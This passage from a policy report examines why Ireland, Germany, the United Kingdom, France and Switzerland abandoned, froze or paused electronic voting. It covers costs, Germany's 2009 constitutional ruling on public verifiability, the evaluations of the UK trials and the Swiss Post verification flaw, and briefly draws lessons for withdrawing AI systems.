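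Two of the critics, McGaley's group and the Irish Computer Society, welcomed the report, according to Silicon Republic's *Lobby groups hail e-voting report* (2006). They had criticised the project for years, and an official body had now rejected the software that counted the votes.

### Sunk costs and storage

Continuing a project cannot recover its sunk costs, so only future costs and benefits should count in deciding whether to go on. Irish ministers found this hard to accept. The Irish Examiner's *International committee may be charged with saving e-voting* reported that Roche said in July 2006 that correcting the software would cost far less than scrapping the machines. But scrapping them would have cost little beyond ending the storage leases. His comparison only works if the purchase price counts as a cost of scrapping, and the state had already paid that price.

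That October, Ahern estimated that the repair would cost €500,000, a figure that covered only the software. He said Ireland would be a "laughing stock" for voting with pencils if the system was not repaired, according to The Irish Times' *Taoiseach defends electronic voting system*. McGaley's group had asked for a full comparison of costs and benefits before any decision to continue, but the department did not carry out a structured analysis until 2008.

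In July 2008 the opposition urged John Gormley of the Green Party, by then environment minister, to sell or recycle the machines, in a debate recorded in the Oireachtas' *Electronic Voting* (2008). Gormley replied that, with about €51.32 million already spent, it was reasonable to pay for proper storage. Machines that might still be useful are worth storing, but their value depended on the cost of making them usable and the chance that anyone would do so, not on the money already spent.

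Gormley also gave a political reason for hesitating. He said he had "a funny feeling" that the opposition would "crow about waste" if he scrapped the machines. Keeping a bad system in storage costs a little every year and attracts little attention, but a minister who ends it has to announce the whole loss at once. When the government decided to scrap the machines, the opposition did attack it over the waste, and complained that the decision had taken too long.

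The delay itself was not very expensive. Storing the machines cost the state between €204,000 and €706,000 a year from 2004 to 2008, The Irish Times' *Shredding of e-voting machines ‘very profitable’ for recycling firm* later reported, or about €2.75 million in all. The auditor had already estimated total spending at €47.5 million to €50 million in 2004. Ending the project that year would have saved a few million euros at most, because the department had bought the machines before the commission existed.

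### Four options and a decision about cost

The department's 2008 paper offered the government four options, which the Comptroller and Auditor General set out in 2009:

- make the changes the commission had recommended, test the system and introduce it nationally
- do the same and add a paper trail
- refer the question to a new, independent electoral commission
- stop the project and dispose of the equipment

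The first option would have left Ireland with machines whose results nobody could check independently. Gormley had objected to this before he became minister, as the opposition reminded him. The second would have answered the main criticism, but in July 2008 he estimated that adding a paper trail would cost about €22 million, and said this was probably a low estimate. The third would have postponed the decision while the storage bills continued.

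In April 2009 the government decided to end electronic voting. The official statement, Department of the Environment, Heritage and Local Government's *Minister Gormley Announces Government Decision to End the Electronic Voting* (2009), gave the cost of modifying the machines as the reason, "especially at a time of more challenging economic conditions", and added that the public seemed broadly satisfied with paper voting. Gormley said the same day that a paper trail would cost up to €27 million and the money "just isn't there", according to The Irish Times' *Gormley scraps e-voting system*. A longer Irish Times report, *E-voting machines to be scrapped at cost of €51 million*, put the figure at €28 million. He also mentioned public confidence and the Dutch and German decisions against voting machines, although the previous summer he had cited Germany as a country that was happy with them.

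Cost explains the timing of this decision better than the decision itself. Doubts about reliability had kept the machines out of use since 2004, including several years when the Irish economy was booming and the government could have paid to repair them. The €27 million or €28 million that Gormley refused to spend was also the cost of making the results verifiable, so it would not have arisen if the machines had been verifiable from the start.

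Still, the commission never found that the system was beyond repair, and a cheap way of adding a paper trail might have saved the project. The recession made the cost of repair impossible to justify, and it allowed the government to cancel the project without saying that the purchase had been a mistake. Gormley refused to criticise the ministers who had bought the machines, though he admitted that machines nobody can use are a waste of money. On balance, the government shelved the system because of doubts about its reliability, then decided against repairing it because of the cost. None of the evidence showed that the 2002 trials had produced a wrong result.

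### What was left to dispose of

The Comptroller and Auditor General put total spending up to May 2009 at €54.4 million, including €41 million for the voting machines. Software, including development and support, cost €828,000, about 1.5 per cent of the total, although the election management software was the part the commission had rejected outright. Consultancy and testing cost €731,000, less than a third of what the state spent on publicity to explain the machines to voters.

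In 2007 the department moved 4,762 machines to an army camp at Gormanston. The others were still at 13 local premises in January 2010, according to the Oireachtas (2010). One lease in Cork city, at €25,200 a year, was due to run until 2024, and one in Cavan-Monaghan, at €16,800 a year, until 2029. The machines were expected to last twenty years, so the state had rented space for some of them beyond their expected life. Consultants recommended ending seven of the leases, and the department ended the first three without extra payments.

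The auditor said that abandoning a project that is not working is "the correct course" because it avoids spending more public money on something ineffective. This was a general view of large computer projects, in a chapter that also covered a failed system for online public services. The auditor had not examined whether the voting machines could count accurately. Five years earlier, the same office had found the decision to go ahead reasonable. The two judgments are compatible because the commission's findings and the cost of a repair became known only after the purchase.

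In 2012 a recycling company in Tullamore bought all the machines for €70,267, the best of seven offers (Irish Examiner, *€55m e-voting machines sold for just €70,000*). The state had expected to pay someone to take them away, and the sale ended storage costs of €140,000 a year. The state received €9.37 for each machine, after agreeing in 2003 to pay €4,508 apiece, plus tax, for most of them.

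## Germany: a constitutional judgment without evidence of error

On 3 March 2009, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that using the country's electronic voting machines in the 2005 federal election had been unconstitutional, because ordinary citizens could not check the count. The court did not need to ask whether the machines worked, whereas the Irish commission had advised against Ireland's system because nobody had shown that it worked.

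### How the case reached the court

German towns had tried mechanical vote counters since the 1960s, but these saved little time for their cost and often could not handle a long list of candidates. In 1997 Nedap applied for approval of an electronic machine. The interior ministry's ordinance under the Federal Electoral Act, which contained the detailed rules, did not cover computers. The national metrology institute nevertheless gave the machine a good technical report, and a test in Cologne went well. The ministry amended the ordinance in April 1999, in time for the European elections that June.

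Towns wanted faster results, lower costs and fewer spoiled ballots. According to NDI's *The Constitutionality of Electronic Voting in Germany*, voters found the machines easy to use, and officials managed with fewer polling stations and staff. By the federal election of September 2005, at least 1,921 polling districts had machines, according to one of the two citizens who challenged the result.

They first complained to the Bundestag, the federal parliament, which examines objections to its own election. They asked for the affected constituencies to vote again on paper. In December 2006 the Bundestag unanimously rejected both objections as manifestly unfounded. It argued that people may presume a technical system works once specialists have examined it, and that anyone could watch staff print the totals and enter them in the record. If there was any doubt, officials could print all the stored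 votes as ballot papers and count them by hand.

The two citizens then went to the Constitutional Court, which heard the case on 28 October 2008. The Chaos Computer Club, an association of computer hackers, told the judges about the Dutch tests of a closely related model. It also argued that better technical protection would not help, because it would complicate the machines and leave even fewer people able to examine them. The interior ministry replied that no voting method is completely secure. It added that any fraud would affect only the local result, because each town stored its own machines. The court did not have to settle this dispute about security.

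### Why elections have to be public

The Basic Law, Germany's constitution, requires federal elections to be general, direct, free, equal and secret, but it does not say that they must be public. The court derived the principle that elections must be public from Article 38, on elections, together with Article 20, on the basic character of the state, and gave three grounds for it.

Democracy was the most important principle in the judgment. By electing a parliament, citizens hand over the power that all other state bodies then exercise, so a defect in the election would affect the legitimacy of everything that follows. Citizens must be able to rule out or correct manipulation and to refute unjustified suspicion. Officials' duty to run the election properly is not enough. The judges wanted voters to have "well-founded trust", whereas many Dutch voters had trusted and liked their machines without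 knowing whether they were safe.

The court also argued that in a republic, elections are the joint concern of all citizens. Checking them is therefore a task for citizens as well as officials, and each citizen must be able to "comprehend and verify" the central steps without special technical knowledge.

The remaining ground was the rule of law, which requires the state to exercise its power openly enough for citizens to see and control it. This is the only ground not specific to elections, but the court gave it only a few sentences, so the judgment is hard to extend to other software that the state uses.

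The court concluded from these grounds that the public must be able to check every essential step of an election, unless another constitutional interest justifies an exception. The essential steps include the nomination of candidates, the vote (except for the secret marking of the ballot) and the count. Some office work can be done in private, such as a returning officer's preparations for the public meeting that establishes the result. When voting machines are used, the standard of public verifiability requires that any citizen be able to check the essential steps reliably and without expert knowledge.

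### Why certification and published code are not enough

The judges thought software needed special precautions partly because outsiders cannot follow a calculation inside a machine, so errors are hard to notice. Their other reason was that one faulty program can affect every machine that runs it, while a polling officer who miscounts or cheats affects only one polling station. This second reason weakens the ministry's argument about local storage because, as the complainants had pointed out, someone working for the manufacturer could alter the software without breaking into any town's storeroom.

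The court also said that fraud in an ordinary paper election is "virtually impossible", or at least takes considerable effort and carries a high risk of discovery. It gave no figures, and it is doubtful that such fraud is virtually impossible. But the court's argument holds as long as fraud is difficult and risky. Changing the paper results in hundreds of polling stations would take many people, any of whom might be caught or talk.

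According to the court, voters must be able to verify that the machine has recorded their vote correctly, as a basis for the count or at least for a later recount. A message on a display is not enough, because the voter still has to trust the program behind it. A machine may therefore not store votes only in electronic memory. Printing the stored votes and counting them by hand, as the Bundestag suggested, would not solve the problem, because the printouts would come from a memory that voters had been unable to check.

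The court held that official testing of a sample machine, however thorough, does not replace the citizen's own check. It held the same for a package of other measures, such as guarded storage, comparison with the approved sample, criminal penalties and local organisation of the election. Such measures may well make errors and fraud less likely, but citizens still have to take someone else's word for the result.

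The complainants had also demanded the test reports and the source code. The court did not think publishing them would contribute much, because only specialists can evaluate such documents and the tests take place long before anyone votes. The court's standard is stricter than the Irish commission's, since a machine that met every condition on the Irish list would still have been unconstitutional in Germany without a record that voters could check.

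### Speed, spoiled ballots and secrecy

The Bundestag had pointed out that Germany already allowed postal voting, which the public cannot fully observe because nobody watches postal voters fill in their ballots. The court accepted postal voting as an exception because it enables more people to vote, and general suffrage is a constitutional principle. It then asked whether voting machines served any purpose as important.

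Machines can prevent unintentionally spoiled ballots and counting errors, which helps ensure that all votes count equally. The judges did not decide how much this mattered, because a machine that also makes an independent record has the same advantages. They added that voters could also make mistakes on the Nedap machines. For example, a voter might press the "invalid" key in the belief that it would correct an earlier entry.

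Secrecy did not justify an exception either. The court found no conflict between secret and public elections, although the Bundestag had seen one. Voters mark their ballots in secret, and the rest of the procedure can be public. Letting a voter check how the machine recorded her vote does not reveal it to anyone else.

The court also found that speed did not justify limiting public scrutiny of the count. The new Bundestag has to meet in good time after an election, but the constitution does not require a result shortly after the polls close. Hand counts had usually produced a preliminary result within hours.

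The court did not have to give up a substantial benefit for verifiability in any of these cases. Either a machine with an independent record would offer the same benefit, or paper voting already did. The judgment therefore offers little guidance on what should happen when a system that nobody can check does something valuable that no checkable system can do.

### What the court left in place

The court struck down the ordinance but upheld the Federal Electoral Act, so it did not rule out voting machines altogether. The Act allowed machines "in place of" ballot papers and ballot boxes, and the court upheld it because this wording does not exclude machines that make a separate record. The ordinance failed because it did nothing to ensure that the ministry approved only machines citizens could check. The judges considered reading this requirement into the ordinance but decided against it, because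 there were several ways to meet the requirement, the ordinance did not indicate which to use, and the ministry had told the court that it thought such checks neither legally necessary nor expedient.

The court gave examples of acceptable systems, such as machines with a paper trail and systems in which the voter marks a ballot paper and a digital pen or scanner also records the choice electronically. The judges expressly left open whether other techniques could meet the standard.

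The court also left the 2005 result in place. One complainant had argued that he should not have to prove that the machines changed the result, because they left no practical way to prove it. The court replied that there was no indication of malfunction or manipulation, and that any effect on the Bundestag's composition was marginal at most. It gave more weight to preserving a parliament that people had elected in good faith. It also considered that the breach had been unintentional and that the law had been unclear at the time.

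As with the Dutch machines, the lack of any indication of error is only weak evidence that none occurred. But it makes sense to require more evidence for undoing an election than for stopping the use of a machine. Germany could return to paper with little effect on anyone's rights, whereas a partial rerun could have removed members of parliament on a suspicion that nobody could support with a specific fact. The court therefore applied two burdens of proof, rejecting the machines for future elections unless citizens could check them but letting the past result stand unless there was evidence against it.

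The court left several complaints undecided, including whether the machines met the ministry's own technical guidelines and whether the ministry should have published the test documents. On publication, the judges said only that it would not be enough. Some reactions missed this, including a Chaos Computer Club statement, quoted on the dictionary site PONS, which said that the court had rebuffed the secrecy about how the machines worked.

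Early legal commentary was more careful. Three weeks after the decision, the Library of Congress wrote in *Germany* (2009) that the ruling "may prevent" the use of voting machines in future elections. In *Unconstitutional use of electronic voting machines*, Opitz-Talidou (2009) thought the same requirement would apply to any electronic voting system, including one without machines in polling stations. She also noted that the court had not explained how people could come to trust complex computer procedures.

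### Mathematical proof or a citizen's own eyes

The main objection to the judgment is that a citizen watching a paper count sees very little, while cryptography could let her check the whole election. The computer scientist Melanie Volkamer, who had been an expert witness at the hearing, helped develop this argument. *Öffentlichkeit vs. Verifizierbarkeit* ("Public nature versus verifiability"), by Henning, Demirel and Volkamer (2012), describes how such a cryptographic system works.

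The machine encrypts each vote together with a random number, so that two votes for the same candidate look different. Before voting, the voter can cast as many test votes as she likes, and for each one the machine must produce proof that it encrypted her choice correctly. Nothing distinguishes a test vote from a real one in advance, so a machine that altered votes would risk being caught. She takes home a receipt with her encrypted vote and can later check that the same code appears on a public website. After the polls close, several servers in turn shuffle the votes and change their encryption, so that nobody can trace a vote to a voter. Each server publishes a mathematical proof that it has not altered or replaced any votes. The authorities then decrypt the votes, and anyone can count them.

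Someone who attends a paper count can watch one polling station on one evening. With this system, she could later check her own vote and the count in every polling station, from home and as often as she wanted. Henning and colleagues conclude that mathematical verification goes well beyond what paper offers. They think German law should allow it because the court mentioned paper records only as examples.

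Their own calculations show that the protection in a close race depends on how many voters test a ballot. In the Tübingen constituency in the 2011 state election in Baden-Württemberg, the Greens beat the Christian Democrats by 30,500 votes to 30,479, so switching 11 votes would have changed the winner. If every voter tested one of two encrypted ballots and cast the other, each altered vote would have a 50 per cent chance of escaping notice, and the chance that all 11 escaped would be (1/2)¹¹, or about 0.05 per cent. But voters do not have to test anything. If only one in ten did, each altered vote would have a 95 per cent chance of escaping, and the chance for all 11 would be 0.95¹¹, or about 57 per cent. Printed paper trails also depend on voters checking them.

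When a voter complains that the machine encrypted the wrong choice, many systems also provide no way to tell whether it did, or whether the voter made a mistake or is lying to disrupt the election. Henning and colleagues considered abandoning and repeating an election after a set number of complaints, but this would make elections hard to run and give troublemakers an easy way to stop one. Complaints about the public list or the count are easier to settle, because the receipts and proofs are either right or wrong.

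Henning and colleagues deliberately left aside whether people without expert knowledge can follow these checks, although the court had required this. Within months of the judgment, Buchmann and Volkamer had asked in *Verifiability in Electronic Voting* whether voters need only a checking tool they can use without special knowledge, or must also understand how it works. In their view, encrypted receipts provide stronger verification, but readable paper receipts are easier to explain.

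The court's requirement that citizens "comprehend" the central steps suggests that using a tool is not enough. Supporters of cryptography can reply that a voter may give her receipt to someone she trusts, or use checking software from an organisation independent of the authorities. This is better than trusting a single manufacturer, but she would still be relying on experts.

*E-Voting*, a discussion paper for the Bundestag's technology assessment office (Ehrenberg-Silies, Busch-Heizmann and Lüddecke 2022), stated that internet voting with full mathematical verification could satisfy the principle of public elections better than paper, unless the principle means that everyone must understand the whole process. The final study, also called *E-Voting* (Ehrenberg-Silies, Busch-Heizmann and Lüddecke 2023), attributed this view to some experts and added a reply. It argued that most voters never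 attend a count, but they can rely on other citizens being free to do so, and nobody selects these observers or can predict who they will be. It added that a small group of auditors can never inspire the same confidence, because someone could influence or bribe them.

This reply works well against appointed auditors but is less convincing against published proofs, which any mathematician can examine without asking permission. Still, far fewer people can examine a cryptographic proof than a paper count, which almost anyone can check. After a close result, a losing candidate's supporters may trust the mathematicians no more than the officials.

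Verification can also mislead people who do not understand its design. In 2021 the Christian Democrats chose their leader in an online vote of 1,001 delegates, who could use a code to look up their votes afterwards. Researchers cited in the 2023 study found a possible attack on this system. Someone who controlled the server or the delegates' devices could have given the same code to several delegates who had chosen the same candidate. Each would have looked up the code and seen the right name, but the system would have counted fewer votes than they had cast. The party confirmed the result by postal ballot, which the law required anyway.

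Some researchers have tried to make the checking more visible. In a simulated internet election with 150 participants in Bochum, which the science news service idw reported, some voters watched live video of a printer producing their encrypted vote. The vote was printed as a machine-readable code, so voters could not tell by looking at it whether it contained the right choice, although seeing the paper come out may well be reassuring.

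### Why the machines have not returned

Buchmann and Volkamer hoped that Germany would return to electronic voting at the 2013 federal election. That year a parliamentary commission on the internet and digital society rejected both voting machines and internet voting, citing a lack of transparency and security as well as unsolved cryptographic problems. NDI reports no moves to adopt machines that meet the court's requirements.

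The law would allow such machines, but there is little reason to buy them. The Nedap machines appealed largely because they saved staff and time. A machine with a paper trail needs a printer, secure storage for the paper and people to count at least some of it. The Chaos Computer Club called the judgment a "de-facto ban", arguing that the machines stop making economic sense as soon as one voter asks for a recount. This is an exaggeration, since a recount in one polling station is not a recount of the whole country. Still, the expense is hard to justify when hand counts already produce a result on election night. Some questions that Buchmann and Volkamer listed in 2009 also remain open, such as how many polling stations should count the paper.

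Most of the later debate has been about internet voting, which many Germans want. In one representative survey, 56 per cent of eligible voters said they would prefer to vote online in the 2017 federal election, and in another, from August 2021, 63 per cent wanted the option in future. Ehrenberg-Silies and colleagues nevertheless concluded in 2023 that internet voting was unlikely for federal elections in the near future. They saw no reason for the court to change its interpretation and doubted that it would solve any important problem. They also warned that someone could falsely claim to have hacked an election, and that the authorities would find this very hard to disprove without a recount the public could follow. The court had similarly said that citizens must be able to refute unjustified suspicion.

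Some other German elections use online voting. The Federal Administrative Court upheld an online election at the University of Jena. In May 2023, 20 million of about 51 million eligible voters could vote online in elections to the boards of social insurance funds. Few did so, with an online share of 10 per cent at Techniker and 2.4 per cent at DAK, both large funds. Turnout fell at all five funds that offered online voting. The constitution does not expressly prescribe the principles of parliamentary elections for such bodies, and they have more freedom to decide how they vote.

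The federal office for information security, the BSI, has since published *A Study of Mechanisms for End-to-End Verifiable Online Voting* (2024), an introduction to the available methods. According to heise online's *BSI study*, it concluded that there is no universal protection against manipulated voting devices. The method easiest to add to an existing system has weaknesses, and stronger ones need more complicated cryptography or infrastructure.

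According to the Federal Returning Officer, the section of the Federal Electoral Act that permits voting machines was still current law in January 2022. Voters in the February 2025 federal election again marked paper ballots.

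## The United Kingdom: evaluations of trial elections

From 2000 to 2007 the United Kingdom government let English councils try new voting methods at local elections, with real candidates and binding results. It hoped to hold a general election with electronic voting some time after 2006, but the country never had a national system to withdraw. The evaluations of the trials gave the government little reason to continue. Most people who voted electronically liked it, but electronic voting was expensive and had little visible effect on turnout, and suppliers had barely tested some of the systems.

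### Seven years of trials

The first trials, in May 2000, included touchscreen voting machines in three areas, according to Olivier-Wright and White. In 2002, some councils offered voting by internet, telephone and text message. Government Technology's *England Tests E-Voting* reported that about half the votes in the St Albans trial came by internet or telephone, and that four in ten Liverpool voters used one of these three methods.

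In 2003 there were 17 trials of electronic voting, some of which included digital television or voting kiosks. The minister Nick Raynsford told Parliament that about a fifth of voters in these areas chose an electronic method (Hansard, 2003). That December the Electoral Commission advised that the country was not ready for electronic voting at the following year's European elections, according to The Register's *UK 'not ready' for e-voting* (2003). The government also decided against trials of electronic voting in 2006. A minister said it was still considering "how security could be guaranteed", in a debate reproduced on Open Rights Group's *Jim Murphy MP*.

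Electronic voting resumed in May 2007 in five areas. Rushmoor offered internet voting, while Sheffield, Shrewsbury & Atcham, South Bucks and Swindon offered internet and telephone voting. Swindon also put networked laptops in its polling stations so that people could vote at any station. Six councils, including South Bucks, tried electronic counting, in which scanners read paper ballots.

In three of the four areas that had tried electronic voting before, fewer people used it in 2007 than in 2003. The Electoral Commission's *Electronic voting* (2007), its evaluation of the five trials, attributed this mainly to a new rule that voters had to apply by post beforehand. Between 16.3 and 17.7 per cent of voters used electronic voting where it stayed open until the polls closed, compared with 3.4 per cent in Sheffield, where it closed three days early.

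### Turnout and cost

The law required the Commission to judge whether each trial made voting easier, raised turnout, reduced fraud or changed the cost of the election. Voters' opinions were mostly favourable. Of those who voted by internet in 2007, 87 per cent found it easy. Voting by telephone was harder, but 22 per cent of those who chose it said they would otherwise have had difficulty voting.

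The main aim of the trials was to raise turnout, but the results were weak. In South Bucks, 71 per cent of the electronic voters interviewed said they would have voted anyway. Some councils' own surveys suggested that up to 25 to 30 per cent of electronic voters would not have voted otherwise, but people are not very reliable judges of what they would have done. *E-voting: why it was abandoned in the UK*, by Mark Pack, a Liberal Democrat party worker, reports that average turnout in the 2003 electronic voting trials fell by 0.4 per cent compared with the last similar elections. *Turnout in the 2003 pilots*, a table based on official figures, also shows a small average fall.

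Voting entirely by post raised turnout much more than electronic voting did. Councils that tried it in 2003 had an average turnout of about 50 per cent, compared with a third across England. The government could therefore raise turnout without new voting technology, although larger postal trials in 2004 led to allegations of fraud and late delivery.

Each electronic voting trial in 2007 cost about £600,000 to £1.1 million extra, or £100 to £600 for each person who voted electronically. The Commission did not conclude that electronic voting must always be expensive, because each council had paid for a complex one-off system with far more capacity than it needed. A shared national system might cost much less per vote, but the trials could not show that it would.

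### Too little time to test

The timetable was tight from the start. In December 2006 the Commission told the government that only three of the seven councils that had applied to try electronic voting had shown they could manage the project and its risks. The government approved those three and two of the others. The Commission was satisfied that the councils had revised their plans, but officials in one area told the Open Rights Group that their own plan had hardly changed and that they had never heard of the Commission's criticisms.

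Suppliers were chosen two to three months before the elections. In most areas the only formal testing was by council staff, who tried out the system shortly before voting began. If they had found a serious fault, there would have been no time to fix and retest the software. Many councils assumed that the ministry had examined the suppliers' systems more thoroughly than it had. The ministry's security auditors often had to accept suppliers' assurances because the documents they needed did not exist. In Swindon the supplier changed the system in response to the audit the night before voting opened, and voting started a few hours late.

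Nobody reported a significant security incident in any of the five areas. The Commission called this "fortuitous" and attributed the trials' relative success partly to "good luck". It had been more confident in *Modernising elections* (2002), its evaluation of the 2002 trials. Their main aim was to establish that the new methods were secure and reliable, and the Commission wrote that "this was achieved", though it wanted further trials. Both years had a similar lack of incidents, but the later judgment is better founded because the Commission took account of how little testing there had been.

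The Commission also found that the 2007 systems had no verifiable audit trails. Suppliers' staff often counted the electronic votes, and everyone else had to trust the technology.

### What the observers saw

The May 2007 elections were also the first at which the United Kingdom allowed accredited observers. The Open Rights Group sent 20 to the English trials and four to Scotland, which was counting its votes electronically. The group campaigned against electronic voting and so was not neutral, but its *May 2007 Election Report* (2007) gives a detailed account of what its observers could and could not check.

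Observers could watch polling stations and counts, where many of the problems were obvious. In Swindon, seven of the nine polling stations they visited had trouble with their laptops, and at one station all ten laptops were out of action for at least six hours. The Commission put the total lost time in Swindon at 28 hours, or 3 per cent of voting hours. That sounds less serious, but many short failures could add up to it. In Rushmoor, a Labour candidate logged on at six in the morning to vote for himself and found his party's logo beside his Conservative opponent's name. The supplier corrected the ballot within an hour, after one person had voted.

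The observers saw much less of how the electronic votes were stored and counted. Two suppliers showed them servers said to be receiving votes, but the observers could not confirm this. The third did not let them onto the floor where its servers stood. In Rushmoor, officials asked them not to look at the laptops processing the votes, although press photographers were taking pictures of the same screens. In Swindon, compact discs said to contain the votes arrived at the count, but no observer had seen anyone copy the votes onto them.

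Some systems gave internet voters a receipt code to check after the election. About 100 people in Swindon checked theirs, and nobody in South Bucks asked to. Rushmoor published its codes in a 69-page file of computer markup without instructions. The Open Rights Group argued that the receipts gave false reassurance, because a system could show a voter the right code and still count a different vote.

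The group concluded that it "cannot express confidence" in the results in the areas it had observed, but it did not claim that they were wrong. It thought error more likely than fraud, but could not rule out either because its observers could not see the crucial steps.

Electronic counting gave clearer evidence of error because the paper ballots still existed. In one ward in Breckland, Norfolk, the scanners counted 288 votes in the district election. A Green Party agent became suspicious because voters there had also received a ballot paper for a town election, which produced 653 votes. A hand count of the district ballots found 656. The electronic count had missed 56.1 per cent of the votes, a figure the Open Rights Group mistakenly described as the increase in the hand count. The winner was the same, and the original figures remained the official result.

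The rules for these trials discouraged checking the scanners' results by hand. The returning officer, who is responsible for the count, could refuse a recount as unreasonable unless there was reason to believe that the scanners had misread votes. Often only a hand count of some ballots could have provided such a reason.

The Commission and the Open Rights Group sometimes judged the same count very differently. The Commission listed South Bucks as an area where electronic counting had succeeded. Observers there watched technicians struggle through the night to extract the results, which officials only began to declare nearly 13 hours after the polls closed. Both descriptions are defensible, since the system eventually produced results. However, neither the council nor the observers had received a full explanation of what had gone wrong.

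### What a successful trial can show

Trials are a good way to find out what a system costs, whether people can use it and how many choose to. They also expose failures that nobody anticipated, such as the laptop problems in Swindon. The effect on turnout is harder to measure because turnout also depends on the candidates and the campaign, but trials can still detect a large effect, such as that of postal voting.

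A few trials reveal little about rare faults. A system with a one in twenty chance of failing seriously at each election would have about a 77 per cent chance (0.95⁵) of passing five trials without a serious failure. There were about 32 trials of electronic voting between 2002 and 2007. Even if all of them had used the same system and none had failed, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 9 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. But the systems differed, so a good result for one was weak evidence about the others.

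Hidden faults are a worse problem, because more trials do not help if nobody can tell when a result is wrong. The error in Breckland was discovered because votes were missing and there was a second election to compare. If votes had been credited to the wrong candidate, none would have been missing, and internet voting left no paper to count. The Irish trials of 2002 had the same limitation.

Trials also do not show how well a system would withstand a determined attack. The law allowed them only at local elections, where an attacker has less to gain than at a general election. Someone who found a weakness would have good reason to wait for a general election before exploiting it.

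Tests outside real elections can fill some of these gaps. The Commission wanted an official body to certify systems after mock elections, attempted break-ins and a review of the most important code. In a mock election, the testers know how every vote was cast, so they can check whether the system recorded it correctly. The secret ballot prevents this check in a real election. Such tests can still miss rare faults, but the government would have learned more about accuracy from them than from another round of local trials.

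### No formal cancellation

In August 2007 the Commission called for the trials to stop, describing their level of risk as "unacceptable". It recommended a national strategy for modernising elections, a central process for testing and approving systems, and about six months between hiring a supplier and holding the election. It had already made all three recommendations in 2003, when the government replied that thinking on electronic voting was "not yet sufficiently mature" for a detailed plan. The Commission also wanted people to register to vote individually, rather than by household, before any further trials.

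The government's reply, published in November 2007, rejected the Commission's view of the risk. It defended trials as a "sensible and proportionate method of gathering important evidence" and said that Parliament had already debated and rejected individual registration. By October 2008 the government had held no more trials and was "taking stock" of the earlier ones, according to a written answer quoted in *No e-voting in next year's elections* (Hogge, 2008). Money for further work was still available. Wills was more definite, telling campaigners at a meeting that no trials were planned in the foreseeable future, according to Open Rights Group's *Individual voter registration is the current focus for electoral modernisation*.

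The law still required ministers to consider any council's application to hold a trial, according to Hansard's *Voting Methods* (2008). In March 2010 the government acknowledged public concerns about the security, transparency and cost-effectiveness of remote electronic voting, and recommended keeping the subject under review. This was the closest it came to a final decision, but the government did not cancel electronic voting. It could give up electronic voting by holding no more trials, whereas the algorithms it later withdrew were already in use.

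Security was only part of the reason the United Kingdom cancelled electronic voting. If it had raised turnout substantially at a reasonable price, the government would have had a strong motive to pay for better testing. But the trials showed little benefit to weigh against the security risk. The cancellation therefore supports withholding an AI system whose benefits are small, but is a weaker precedent for withdrawing one that does something valuable.

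Official interest in online voting later revived. In *Speaker's Commission on Digital Democracy* (2014), a submission to a parliamentary inquiry, the Electoral Commission wrote that electronic voting should be part of the discussion about modernising elections. It suggested starting with a group of voters who find it hard to vote in person, such as those living overseas, once the security problems had been solved. Individual registration, one of the conditions from 2007, had by then been introduced, but the Commission was still asking for a national strategy.

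In January 2015 the inquiry recommended that all voters should have the option of secure online voting by 2020. The government did not introduce it, and voters at the local elections of May 2025 and May 2026 still used paper ballots.

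## Countries that kept, froze or restarted electronic voting

In all four countries that gave up electronic voting, critics complained that nobody could check the count, and officials could go back to paper ballots. Both were also true in France, where some towns still vote on machines. The cancellations alone cannot show that these two conditions lead governments to withdraw a system, because the conditions may have been just as common where electronic voting continued.

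### The same machines in France

Nedap made most of France's voting machines as well as those used in the Netherlands, Germany and Ireland, so France is the closest comparison. All four countries bought similar paperless machines, and nobody had shown that a machine had changed a result in any of them.

| Country | Extent of use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | About 90 per cent of voters in 2006 | Withdrawn in 2007 |
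| Germany | Roughly two million voters in 2005 | Ruled unconstitutional in 2009 |
| Ireland | Seven constituencies in 2002 | Withheld from 2004, ended in 2009 |
| France | About 1.5 million voters, 3 per cent of the electorate | No new towns since 2008, existing machines still in use |

In 2008 the French interior ministry stopped more towns from acquiring voting machines but let those that already had them continue using them. Fabienne Balussou, a senior ministry official, confirmed under oath in February 2025 that the freeze was still in place, according to the record of a parliamentary inquiry, the Assemblée nationale's *Commission d'enquête concernant l'organisation des élections en France* (2025). She attributed the freeze to possible security risks, raised notably by the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. ANSSI was created only in 2009, so the first warnings must have come from elsewhere.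 In *Levée du moratoire relatif à l'utilisation des machines à voter*, Pauget, a member of parliament who wants the freeze lifted, attributes it to technical incidents in other countries.

France and Germany are useful to compare because only a small share of voters used the machines in either country, and the evidence against the machines was much the same. The German court required a count that ordinary citizens can check, and no French court has imposed a comparable rule. This legal difference is the most obvious explanation for the different outcomes, although the German ruling also depended on two citizens who were willing to pursue their complaint for years.

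The freeze is hard to defend on technical grounds, because machines that are too risky for a new town are also too risky for the 63 towns that already have them. It also prevents those towns from replacing or updating their machines, so a measure adopted for security keeps ageing equipment in use. Le Grip raised this problem with the government in November 2024 in *Utilisation et renouvellement des machines à voter*.

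The towns that use the machines formed an association in 2014. It told the Assemblée nationale that the freeze resulted from ignorance, and compared the machine to a cash register, closed and isolated, with its own battery. Isolation does not prevent the attacks shown in the Dutch tests, which required a few minutes with the machine and no network connection. Pauget adds that no reported incident since 2004 has cast doubt on a French result, but this is weak evidence without a paper trail.

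*Mediapart* (Sibaud, 2026), a post on the free-software site LinuxFr, quotes a report by the Observatoire du vote on the 2024 elections. The report found 3.5 to 4.5 times as many discrepancies between the number of votes and the number of signatures on the voter list where people voted by computer. This suggests that something goes wrong more often than with paper, but it does not necessarily mean that the software miscounted, since a voter who signs the list and leaves before confirming her choice would also produce a discrepancy.

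The government has known of a possible fix since at least December 2021, when it sent Parliament a report containing ANSSI's recommendations, which included machines that print a paper ballot. In January 2025 it told Le Grip that a technical working group was studying what lifting the freeze would require. A month later, 17 years after the freeze began, Balussou said the matter "remains under study".

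### Switzerland's pause

Switzerland stopped internet voting in 2019 and restarted it in 2023. The cantons, which run elections and referendums, had made internet voting available in more than 150 municipalities, according to *Electronic Voting Worldwide*.

In February 2019 Swiss Post, the state-owned postal company, invited hackers to attack its new voting system before any canton used it. It had also released the source code. Within weeks researchers found a significant flaw, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Media releases*. It was in the part that lets outsiders check the count. Someone who controlled one of the servers that shuffle the encrypted votes could have replaced votes and still produced a proof that passed as valid.

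This flaw did not affect the older system that four cantons were using, and it would not have helped an outsider break in. But at the end of March, after the hacking test, the Chancellery announced that Swiss Post's system would not be available for the vote in May and said it would review its licensing and certification procedures. In June the Federal Council, the national government, shelved its plan to make internet voting a regular method. Most of the organisations it had consulted liked the idea in general but thought it was premature.

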